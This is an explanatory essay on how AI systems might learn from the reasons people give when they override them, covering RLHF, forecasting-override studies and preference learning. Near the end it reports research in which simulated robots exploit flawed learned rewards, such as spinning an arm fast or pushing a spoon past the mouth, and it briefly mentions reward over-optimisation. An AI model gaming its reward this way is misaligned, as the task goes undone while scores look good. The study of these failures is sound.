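# Learning from the Reasons People Give When They Override an AI System

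## Overrides, approvals and stated reasons

A person overrides an AI system when they reject or change a decision it has made or proposed. Overrides can be very frequent. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Overrides can be used to improve a system, although most designers have treated high override rates as a fault to reduce. The person has judged the decision wrong, and if they also say why, their explanation may identify a fact, rule or goal that the system missed, which can help improve later decisions.

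In this invented example, a software company uses an AI system to spot customers who may be about to leave. When an account's weekly logins fall by more than half, the system flags the account and proposes an email offering a discount. A reviewer reads each proposal before the email is sent, and one morning she rejects three.

- Account A belongs to a firm that has closed for its company holiday.
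- Account B belongs to a school, whose use falls every summer.
- Account C belongs to a customer whose complaint nobody has resolved.

The log now holds three entries that are identical except for the account name. In each, logins fell by more than half, the system proposed a discount email, and someone rejected the proposal. But an engineer who wanted to prevent a repeat would need a different fix for each account. For account A, the system needs to know the date of the holiday, because a fall in logins a month later could be a real warning. For the school, it needs to know the yearly pattern, so that it compares this July with last July instead of with June. For account C, it needs a rule about how to treat customers, such as making no offers to anyone with an open complaint, and that rule would apply to other accounts too.

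### The basic terms

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The article doesn't require them to explain why, so clicking "reject" is enough.

"Override" here also covers edits. If the reviewer cuts a proposed discount from 20% to 10% and sends the email, she has overridden the system. Singh and colleagues, who write about software that recommends treatments, distinguish between accepting, modifying and rejecting a recommendation. They argue that a modification is the most informative response, because it shows what the person preferred, that the recommendation was nearly right, and which way it should move. That seems correct, but the modification doesn't show why the person made it. The reviewer may have cut the discount because the budget was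 tight, because the customer has never needed much persuading, or because she dislikes discounts, and these reasons have different consequences for the next email.

An approval signal is feedback that shows only whether, or how much, a person likes an output: an accept or reject, a score, or a choice between two outputs. The same signal can reflect very different amounts of thought. Singh and colleagues describe two clinicians who accept a drug recommendation and leave the same "accept" in the log. One accepts it after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium, and the other accepts it because she accepts 95% of all recommendations.

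A stated reason is what a person says, selects or marks to explain an override or a preference, such as a typed sentence or a menu item. Researchers often call it a rationale. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses that term for the short explanation attached to each choice between two robot movements.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One of these, the person's intent, closely resembles the distinction between approval signals and stated reasons. Someone with a household robot can evaluate it (they did or did not like how it cleaned the furniture), instruct it (use a different cleaner), or describe something to it (wooden surfaces of this type always need a special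 cleaner). Metz and colleagues define descriptive feedback as information that complements other feedback, which fairly describes a reason attached to a rejection.

Metz and colleagues also separate feedback about one instance of behaviour from feedback about a feature that many instances share. This distinction does not always match the one between approval signals and reasons, as account A shows. "Closed for the company holiday" is a good reason, but it concerns only one account for a week or two.

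A decision pattern, the last term, is the regular way a system maps situations to decisions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, uses the word "policy" for much the same thing, a function from states to actions. In the example, the pattern might be a one-line rule about logins. It could also be in a prompt (written instructions to a language model), in stored notes that the system consults, or in model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each case, an override does not change the pattern. The three rejections stop three emails that morning, but if logins are still low next week and nobody has changed anything, the system will propose the same three emails again.

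### Five kinds of reason

The fix depends on what was wrong. The table sorts reasons into five kinds and adds two more invented rejections, for accounts D and E.

| Kind of reason | Example | Change it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | Account A's office has closed for a holiday | Supply the fact, with an end date if it will stop being true |
| An exception to a rule | Account B is a school, and it goes quiet every summer | Add a condition to the rule and keep the rule for everyone else |
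| A different goal | Account C has an open complaint, and settling it matters more than winning back logins | Change what the system aims for, or the order of its priorities |
| A personal preference | The reviewer finds the draft for account D too chirpy | Adjust drafts for that reviewer only |
| An error in the system's reasoning | Account E's logins fell from 50 to 30, and the system mistook the 60% that remained for the size of the fall | Correct the faulty step |

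Accounts A and B both went quiet because nobody was at work, but treating the reason as a missing fact is not enough for account A, which belongs to a school. A note that the school is closed until September would prevent this summer's email, but the note would then expire and the system would flag the school again next summer. A standing exception for account A would also be a mistake, because it would hide the account even when its owner really did start to leave.

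Account C probably needs both a new input and a new priority. Here too the system seems to lack a fact, since there is a complaint and the complaints database may not feed the system. But even with that database connected, a system designed only to win back logins might send annoyed customers more discounts, because discounts might work rather well on them. The decision changes only when someone tells the system that the complaint comes first.

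Whether a reason reflects a different goal or a personal preference depends on who gives it and with what authority. A reviewer who thinks the company sends too many discounts may be expressing her own taste or the company's interest. One workable test is whether the company would want a second reviewer to make the same change. It probably wouldn't for a chirpy draft and probably would for the complaint, though someone other than the reviewer may have to confirm the latter.

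Errors in reasoning differ from the other errors because the inputs, the rule and the goal can all be right. Useful feedback identifies the step that is wrong, in this case the percentage. More data about account E would not help, nor would an exception for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a roughly similar tool in machine learning, the process reward model. Developers train it on labels for each step of a chain of reasoning (typically correct, neutral or incorrect) instead of one label for the whole answer.

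Singh and colleagues sort overrides in clinics into five types. A "context" override comes from private information, as when a patient has told the doctor that he is not taking his medicine and the chart does not show it. This is a missing fact, and they would address it by widening the system's inputs. A "protocol" override, as when the clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off, is close to an exception, and they would encode the protocol. A "judgment" override occurs when a doctor has the same information as the system and disagrees with it, and it feeds directly into the system's model of what counts as a good recommendation. This last type seems too coarse because it combines disagreements about goals with objections to the system's inferences. A doctor may weigh the patient's comfort more heavily than the system does, or she may think the software drew a bad inference from a lab result.

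Their remaining types have no counterpart among the five kinds because in these cases the recommendation was fine. In a "workflow" override, the clinician agrees but has no time to act during this visit. In a "capability" override, the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart-failure drug refers the patient to a specialist instead. The nurse needs support, such as a dosing schedule and a check of the relevant lab values, and the recommendation should stay as it is. So before sorting a reason into one of the five kinds, one has to ask whether the override counts against the decision at all.

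Singh and colleagues developed their types from a single deployment and have not yet reported validation results. They expect the types to overlap, and they propose software that estimates a probability for each type because clinicians do not usually label their own overrides.

### How a system learns from approval signals

The best-known way of training AI systems on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not use the reasons behind those judgements. Lambert gives OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, then proceeds as follows.

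1. People compare outputs. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a model that predicts how people would rate an output.
3. Developers train the original system to produce outputs to which the reward model gives high scores.

Overrides can supply the comparisons. Singh and colleagues turn a rejection into a pair in which the person's own choice ranks above the recommendation, and an acceptance into a pair in which the recommendation ranks above the default outcome. For account A, "no email" ranks above "discount email".

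The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a person prefers output $i$ to output $j$, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two outputs. The constant $e$ is 2.718…, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, shown as the fraction on the right, which turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Adding ten to every score, for example, would not change any prediction.

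Fitting means adjusting the reward model's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ to the total that training minimizes, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen output and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen output leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on its weights.

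In the customer accounts example, suppose the reviewer has seen 20 proposals, accepted 17 and rejected those for accounts A, B and C, and the reward model's only input is whether logins fell by more than half. The best fit scores "discount email" above "no email" by $\ln(17/3)$, about 1.73 points, which gives a 0.85 probability that the reviewer accepts the email for any flagged account. A system trained to pick the higher-scoring option would keep proposing the email for every flagged account, including A, B and C, because a comparison carries, in the words of Hwang and colleagues, "at most a single bit of information".

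The formula also treats every judge as equally reliable. Singh and colleagues would multiply the score difference by a number that grows with the person's estimated skill in the field. With a lead of one point, a multiplier of 2 raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 0.62. The adjustment addresses the nurse's problem on a larger scale. In their illustration, 70% of clinicians reject a correct recommendation because they do not feel able to carry it out, and an unweighted model rates the recommendation as bad, an error they call suppression bias. They acknowledge that if the skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will make the model learn it faster.

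In the last step of RLHF, the system generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so if training optimises it too strongly, the system can learn to produce outputs that score well without being better, a failure Lambert discusses as over-optimisation. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

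RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For tasks where a program can check the answer, such as many mathematics problems, developers also train directly on the result of the check. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, trains the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its training data are still pairs of outputs, labelled to show which one someone preferred.

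## What people know that the system does not

The reviewer rejected the email to account A because she knew that the office had closed for a holiday. The system had only the login figures. Her knowledge is an example of unrecorded context, a relevant fact that the person knows but the system's inputs lack. Engineers can sometimes add the missing fact to the inputs, but many such facts are awkward to record. People are also too ready to believe that they know something the system doesn't.

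### Why context goes unrecorded

Account A's holiday affects only one firm, its dates change from year to year, and the reviewer may have heard of it only because her contact mentioned it on the phone. To record such closures for every customer, the company would have to ask each one for its dates every year and enter them. With 2,000 customers and three closures each, that is 6,000 dates a year, most of which would never change a decision. Outdated entries would also cause errors. If the firm moves its holiday from August to July and nobody updates the table, the system will flag the account in July and miss a real fall in August.

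*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, to judge how dangerous a patient's stomach or bowel bleeding is. Blood thinners raise the risk of severe bleeding, but the score does not include them. Adding them would solve only part of the problem, because the health record may not mention the drug if the patient has rarely seen a doctor, whereas the emergency doctor can ask the patient.

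A designer can add a field for blood thinners or company holidays once someone has named them, but many other events are so rare that nobody would think to list them. Suppose 1,000 kinds of unusual event can make a customer go quiet (a flood, a merger, a manager on parental leave), and each kind hits one account in 10,000 in a given month. No single kind would justify its own database field or leave many examples to learn from. Yet if the events are independent, nearly one account in ten will have at least one of them in any month.

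A system that can read emails and calendars might pick up some of this context without anyone filling in a table, for example from an out-of-office reply from account A. It still could not use what the customer said only on the phone.

### Holidays in a forecasting tool

Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, show how much a designer can do with facts that people can name. At Facebook, they built Prophet, a forecasting tool for analysts who know their business well but have little training in statistics. One of their examples is the number of events that Facebook users create each day, which drops around Christmas and New Year. The standard automatic methods they tried all overreacted to the drop, much as the customer system overreacts to a school's summer.

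Prophet treats a series of daily figures as a sum of parts:

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y(t)$ is the figure for day $t$, $g(t)$ is the long-run trend, $s(t)$ is any pattern that repeats weekly or yearly, $h(t)$ is the effect of holidays, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever remains.

A person only has to tell Prophet that there is a yearly pattern. Prophet then builds the pattern from ten pairs of sine and cosine waves, estimating twenty numbers from past data. Given enough history, it would pick up Account B's quiet summers without anyone entering the dates of the school holidays. When Prophet had only one year of Facebook data, it fitted the yearly pattern slightly too closely to that year.

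Prophet's smooth seasonal curves can't capture holidays whose dates change from year to year. Thanksgiving, for example, falls on the fourth Thursday of November, and many countries have holidays that follow the lunar calendar. The analyst therefore supplies a table with each holiday's name, country, and past and future dates. Prophet uses the past dates to estimate how much each holiday raises or lowers the figures, then applies the same change to the future dates. The analyst can also include surrounding days, such as the weekend after Thanksgiving.

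That division of work fails for an event that has not happened before. If account A is closing for the first time, Prophet has no earlier closure from which to estimate the effect. It starts from the assumption that a holiday's effect is probably close to zero, so adding an entry with no past dates would leave the forecast unchanged. Someone would have to supply the size of the effect as well as the date.

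Analysts can also enter the dates of product launches, after which growth may change, and the size of the market, which limits growth. Taylor and Letham's tool is good evidence that context that analysts can name can be easy to encode, but they say they have "only anecdotal empirical evidence" that any of this makes forecasts more accurate.

### The broken leg

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a fact that justifies an override. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person drops the prediction, even if the formula is good, because broken legs are so rare that the formula's data contained none.

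Meehl thought that simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts, so he did not mean this as a general defence of overrides. He and his later co-authors Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many.

Some arithmetic shows how many is too many. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and that an override reverses its answer. When the broken leg is real, the override turns a wrong answer into a right one. When the person has only imagined a broken leg, the override spoils a right answer 90% of the time and repairs a wrong one 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8 correct answers. If $p$ is the share of overrides that rest on a real broken leg, and $a$ is the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases, overrides raise the number of correct answers only when

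$$p > \frac{2a-1}{2a}$$

With $a = 0.9$ the threshold is about 44%, and with $a = 0.7$ it is about 29%. People therefore need to be choosier when the formula is better. (The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly, which they often aren't.)

People can easily imagine broken legs, or special circumstances that seem to justify overriding a forecast. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who explains a jump in sales by saying that customers were stocking up before a price rise. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's price rise, which the forecaster attributes to high interest rates. Fildes and Goodwin think that people can explain almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones, and that this makes them overconfident about their adjustments.

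### Adjusted sales forecasts

Overrides are easy to check in sales forecasting, because the original and adjusted forecasts can both be compared with actual sales. For most overrides, nobody finds out what the rejected decision would have led to.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, planners adjusted the software's forecasts, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more of them went in the wrong direction.

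Fildes and Goodwin's earlier article, apparently on the same data, reports that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. In the three companies where adjustments helped, they cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points, a small gain for so much work. More than a third of the upward adjustments at these companies raised a forecast that was already too high. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend a ban because they consider it unrealistic for most companies, but they do advise planners to record a reason for every adjustment.

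They suggest that large adjustments do better because senior managers notice a big change that goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have reliable news. Many small changes, they suggest, are tweaks to show that the planner is still doing the job. They blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing, for the results of upward adjustments. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, though, a company would gain nothing by telling its planners to make bigger adjustments, because the size of a change only reflects how good the planner's information was.

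At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales, so they might deliberately raise a forecast of 500 units to 550. In the terms of the previous section, the planners had a different goal, and comparing their forecasts with actual sales counted that difference as error. Their method was still flawed, because they had never defined what they were estimating or checked whether they were overstocking.

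*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Goodwin and De Baets) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward ones were especially likely to improve them.

### Merchants who overrode a stock system

Forecast accuracy matters to a company mainly because it affects profit, and two field experiments in car parts measured profit directly. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a retailer whose software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The merchants rejected more than half of the flags and kept the products, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021),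 an article from Kushwaha's own university, George Mason. The retailer wanted to know whether the merchants were being proud or knew something. It followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall figure was negative because nearly all of the products were mature or in decline, and the software did better on those.

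A new part has no sales history, so the software has little data on it, but merchants can learn about it from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so suppliers learn early which parts are failing. In interviews, merchants told the researchers that they talked to suppliers about such things all the time. These conversations probably explain the gain, but the experiment did not test this because it did not vary who talked to whom.

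A later trial had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a car-parts chain change the forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

One possible explanation is that people do better when they correct an input and leave the rest of the calculation to the software. A merchant who hears that a part is failing early knows something about demand, but may not know how many of the part each store should hold. I think this explanation is probably right, but the two trials can't establish it, because they also differed in the task and neither compared correcting an input with overriding the result.

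The gains were also very uneven across products. In the study's web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues sort the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the gross margin each had earned the year before. The top group accounted for about 66% of the total gain and the top two for 97%. In two of the lower groups, overrides clearly reduced profits. The researchers estimate that allowing overrides only in the top three groups would have produced a gain about 7% larger than allowing them everywhere. Yet the merchants intervened almost as widely where they had little to add. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 79% of the low-margin half and 82% of the high-margin half.

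New products again stood out. There were only 521 of them, but the merchants' changes cut their average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

The appendix also works out how good a person's information has to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the software's forecast and $\eta$ the change that the merchant makes. The spread of the errors after the change is

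$$\mathrm{var}[\varepsilon + \eta] = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}[\varepsilon, \eta]$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ are the variances of the errors and of the changes, and the covariance measures how closely the two move together. The changes always add their own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$. To reduce the total, they have to run against the errors strongly enough to pay for it, which means that the covariance must be below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$.

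In the trial, the merchants' changes added 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. Adding twice the covariance to 2,361 gives a net reduction of about 1,768, so the merchants passed. If the covariance had been half that size, the forecasts would have become slightly worse, even though the merchants would still have had information that the software lacked.

### Faulty scores in child welfare

Sometimes a person can see that one of the system's inputs is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. Software calculates risk scores for each child in the report and shows the worker the highest. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's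 approval to decide against investigating. The worker also has the family's records and what the caller said.

For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. According to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers could look up the correct history in the county's data systems and take it into account. Workers also used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring reports for investigation.

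The correct history was already on file, so the remedy was to repair the calculation rather than add a new input. The workers could catch the fault only because they saw the records as well as the score. The case is a reason to show reviewers the underlying facts, although a malfunction is not a randomised trial, and noticing a bad score does not necessarily mean protecting more children.

### A test for information outside the inputs

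A person who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an outcome depends on $X$, which is available to both the algorithm and the expert, and on $U$, which only the expert sees. The expert notices only whether each is high or low, so an algorithm that uses $X$ precisely may predict more accurately than she does. But her predictions contain information about $U$ that no algorithm could extract from $X$.

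Their test therefore ignores who is more accurate. It starts from the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing:

$$H_0: Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's judgement and $X$ is the recorded inputs. The hypothesis is that the expert's judgement gives no information about the outcome among cases with the same recorded inputs. The test has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
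2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, and leave the outcomes alone.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the whole exercise many times.
4. Compare the real judgements with the swapped versions. If the real ones beat nearly all of them, the expert was probably using something outside the inputs.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days of going home. The table compares the doctors with simple rules for admitting everyone above a certain Glasgow-Blatchford score.

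| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome whom the rule or doctor admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors seem to have used relevant information that the score lacked, even though these figures might appear to favour letting the score decide. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs, then tested whether swapping the decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. For most pairs it made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Among the 44 pairs where it did, the swap increased errors in 42 and reduced them in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine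 inputs, that result would be like getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin.

The test can't identify what the doctors knew. It might have been whether a patient took blood thinners, or how ill the patient looked. The result applies only to those nine inputs, so an algorithm with the full health record might capture some of what the doctors used. With many inputs, close matches become scarce and the test loses power. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which would be a serious problem in the customer example because the email is meant to change whether the customer leaves.

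In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah turn the idea into a way of combining people and algorithms. They look for groups of cases that "look the same" to predictive algorithms, rather than cases that are identical. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes such cases as "effectively" identical for making algorithmic predictions. If human judgements help separate good outcomes from bad ones within a group, the combined system uses them there. Otherwise it relies on the algorithm. Alur and colleagues found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases. Their method can identify those cases in advance.

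### When overrides help and when they hurt

The average record of people working with algorithms is poor. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision tasks. Such averages are of limited use in deciding whether to allow overrides, because they can combine tasks where people had extra information with tasks where they had none.

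The measured value of local discretion also depends on what it is compared with. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, a study of car loans, estimates that letting local salespeople adjust the list price raised profits by about 11%, but that a central pricing system using the same lender's data could have raised them by up to a further 20%. Local staff may have information that the list price doesn't reflect and still set worse prices than a good algorithm would. People also don't always use the local knowledge they have. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, who ran pricing experiments on 32,000 products in 12 countries, note that managers often relied on uniform prices across markets.

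Overrides are most likely to help when the person has a specific fact from a source the system can't reach, and the fact warrants a large change. Examples include new car parts and a patient who mentions blood thinners. Overrides tend to hurt when the system has a long, relevant history and the person is reinterpreting the same figures, especially if the new interpretation is more hopeful. A company can therefore concentrate its reviewers' time on new products, unusual cases and expensive decisions.

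It can also change what the system recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess gave people 25 hiring decisions in an online experiment and varied the algorithm that advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when they were unsure. With its help, they outperformed both people alone and the best algorithm alone. The hiring task was hypothetical, so this is weaker evidence about what happens at work than the car-parts trials are.

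In the customer example, the reviewer who rejects the email to account A clearly knows something the system has no way to find out, which is that the office is closed. A colleague who rejects the email to another account because "logins usually bounce back" has a weaker reason, since he is forecasting from data the system already has and may just be optimistic.

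## Why accepting and rejecting do not convey the reason

Suppose the company connects its complaints database, so the system now has a record of account C's open complaint. The system proposes the discount email again, and the reviewer rejects it again. Her click still doesn't show that the complaint was the reason, because the system also records the account's size, country, price plan and much else, any of which could explain the rejection. More decisions would usually narrow the possibilities. But no number of them could identify the holiday as the reason in account A's case, because the system has no record of it.

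### When the feature is in the data

Suppose the system records 20 yes-or-no features of each account, one of which is whether it has an open complaint. The reviewer rejects the email if there is an open complaint and accepts it otherwise. The other 19 features don't affect her decisions, and each is present in half of all accounts, independently of the rest. The system has to infer from her clicks which feature matters.

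Every decision tests all the candidates. When she rejects a proposal, the system can drop any feature that the account lacks, and when she accepts one, it can drop any feature that the account has. Either way, a false candidate has a 50% chance of surviving, so the expected number left after $n$ decisions is

$$19 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

About 9.5 false candidates survive one decision, and about 0.6 survive five. After five decisions, there is still a 45% chance that at least one remains. After nine, the chance is below 4%.

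If the reviewer instead selects "open complaint" from a menu, and that was her reason, her choice rules out the other 19 candidate features at once. Identifying one feature out of 20 takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, and a yes-or-no decision provides at most one bit.

Nine decisions is not many, but real features are seldom independent. If a false feature matches the true one in a fraction $q$ of cases, it fits all $n$ decisions with probability $q^n$. Getting that probability below 5% takes five decisions when $q$ is 50%, 59 when $q$ is 95%, and 299 when $q$ is 99%.

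If the two features always occur together, $q$ is 1 and the system can never rule out the false feature. Suppose the customers with open complaints have so far been exactly those on the old price plan. The system can attribute every rejection to the plan. It might stop making offers to anyone on the old plan, and the mistake would start to matter only when a customer on that plan had no complaint.

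Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, a person sees the robot pick up either a large red box or a small blue one, and prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly using colour alone, and later score a small red box above a large blue one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that, in general, the effects of several features can be separated only if every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always appear together, their effects can't be separated, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data. In one of the paper's examples, questions about work tend to get formally worded answers. Few people rate an informal answer to such a question, so the ratings reveal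 little about whether people want formality there.

The calculation also favours the system by assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that the reason is a single feature. If the reviewer clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, a system that strictly eliminates candidates has a 41% chance of discarding the true feature within five decisions. It has to weigh the evidence instead, which takes more cases. The reason may be a combination of features, as with account B, which is a school and goes quiet in summer. With twenty features, the system would have to consider 190 possible pairs.

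### When the feature is missing from the data

Now suppose that 20% of all login drops are office closures, and that customers whose offices have closed have only a 2% chance of leaving. The other 80% of drops carry a 30% chance. A system with no record of closures estimates one figure for all of them:

$$0.20 \times 0.02 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.244$$

Its estimate of 24.4% is too high for every closed office and too low for the rest. More labels don't correct this, because they only narrow the margin of error around 24.4%, from about eight percentage points with 100 past cases to less than one with 10,000.

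The harm depends on how high the risk must be for an email to be worth sending. If an email is worth sending whenever the risk is above 10%, the system emails everyone and wastes a fifth of its emails on closed offices. If emails are expensive and worth sending only above 27%, the system emails nobody, including the 80% of customers for whom an email would have been worthwhile.

If the system records the month, it may use that as a substitute for the missing feature. Suppose 60% of closures fall in August, but only 5% of other login drops do. Three-quarters of August drops are then closures, and the average risk of leaving is 9% in August, against about 27% in the rest of the year. With the 10% cut-off, the system would ignore every drop in August. It would be right about the closures, but the other quarter of those customers would have a 30% chance of leaving and would get no email.

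Sometimes the missing feature describes the person giving the feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot whose users include medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. If nobody has recorded which users are experts, the reward model cannot distinguish whether niche questions call for jargon or experts simply enjoy it. The same could happen at the software company if one reviewer handles all the large accounts and dislikes discounts. The system would learn that large accounts should not get discounts. The company could avoid this by recording who made each decision and assigning accounts to reviewers at random.

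In cases like these, a stated reason can't single out a feature in the data, but it can tell an engineer what to add.

### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Causal confusion occurs when a system learns a feature that merely accompanied the preferred outcomes instead of the one that made people prefer them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe their paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, as the first systematic study of this problem in learning from preferences. Earlier work had mostly examined systems that copy an expert's actions.

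The researchers used three simulated tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. In the second, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a "true" reward, a formula that scores how well the robot did.

1. They trained an expert robot on the true reward, then recorded 324 attempts at each task while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones.
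2. They formed every possible pair of attempts, 52,326 in all, and used the true reward to label the better one.
3. They trained a reward model on these labels and checked it on pairs from attempts that it had not seen.
4. They trained a new robot to score highly on the reward model, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of robot trained on the reward model | Success of robot trained on the true reward |
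|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted the labels very well, but two of the three robots trained on them almost always failed. The reward models scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The arm's speed isn't part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded attempts. When the robot optimised its score, it moved its arm far faster than in any of those attempts.

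This also explains why the accuracy figures were misleading. The unseen pairs came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs, so the accidental link between speed and reward held in both. A company that tested its customer system on last year's overrides would have the same problem if complaints and the old price plan coincided all year.

The recorded feeding robots nearly always brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. That difference keeps shrinking after the spoon passes the mouth, so the new robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The model used the right feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but in the wrong form. A person who explained her choice by saying "the spoon was closer to the mouth" would have named that feature correctly,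 and the model could still have made this mistake.

Tien and colleagues then removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reaching task, and performance improved greatly. In the scratching task, the reward model could not learn what counts as a scratch from low-level inputs such as positions and forces with any amount of data they tried. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input recording whether the robot had scratched. That input resembles a well-chosen reason because it gives the model a concept it had failed to learn from the low-level inputs.

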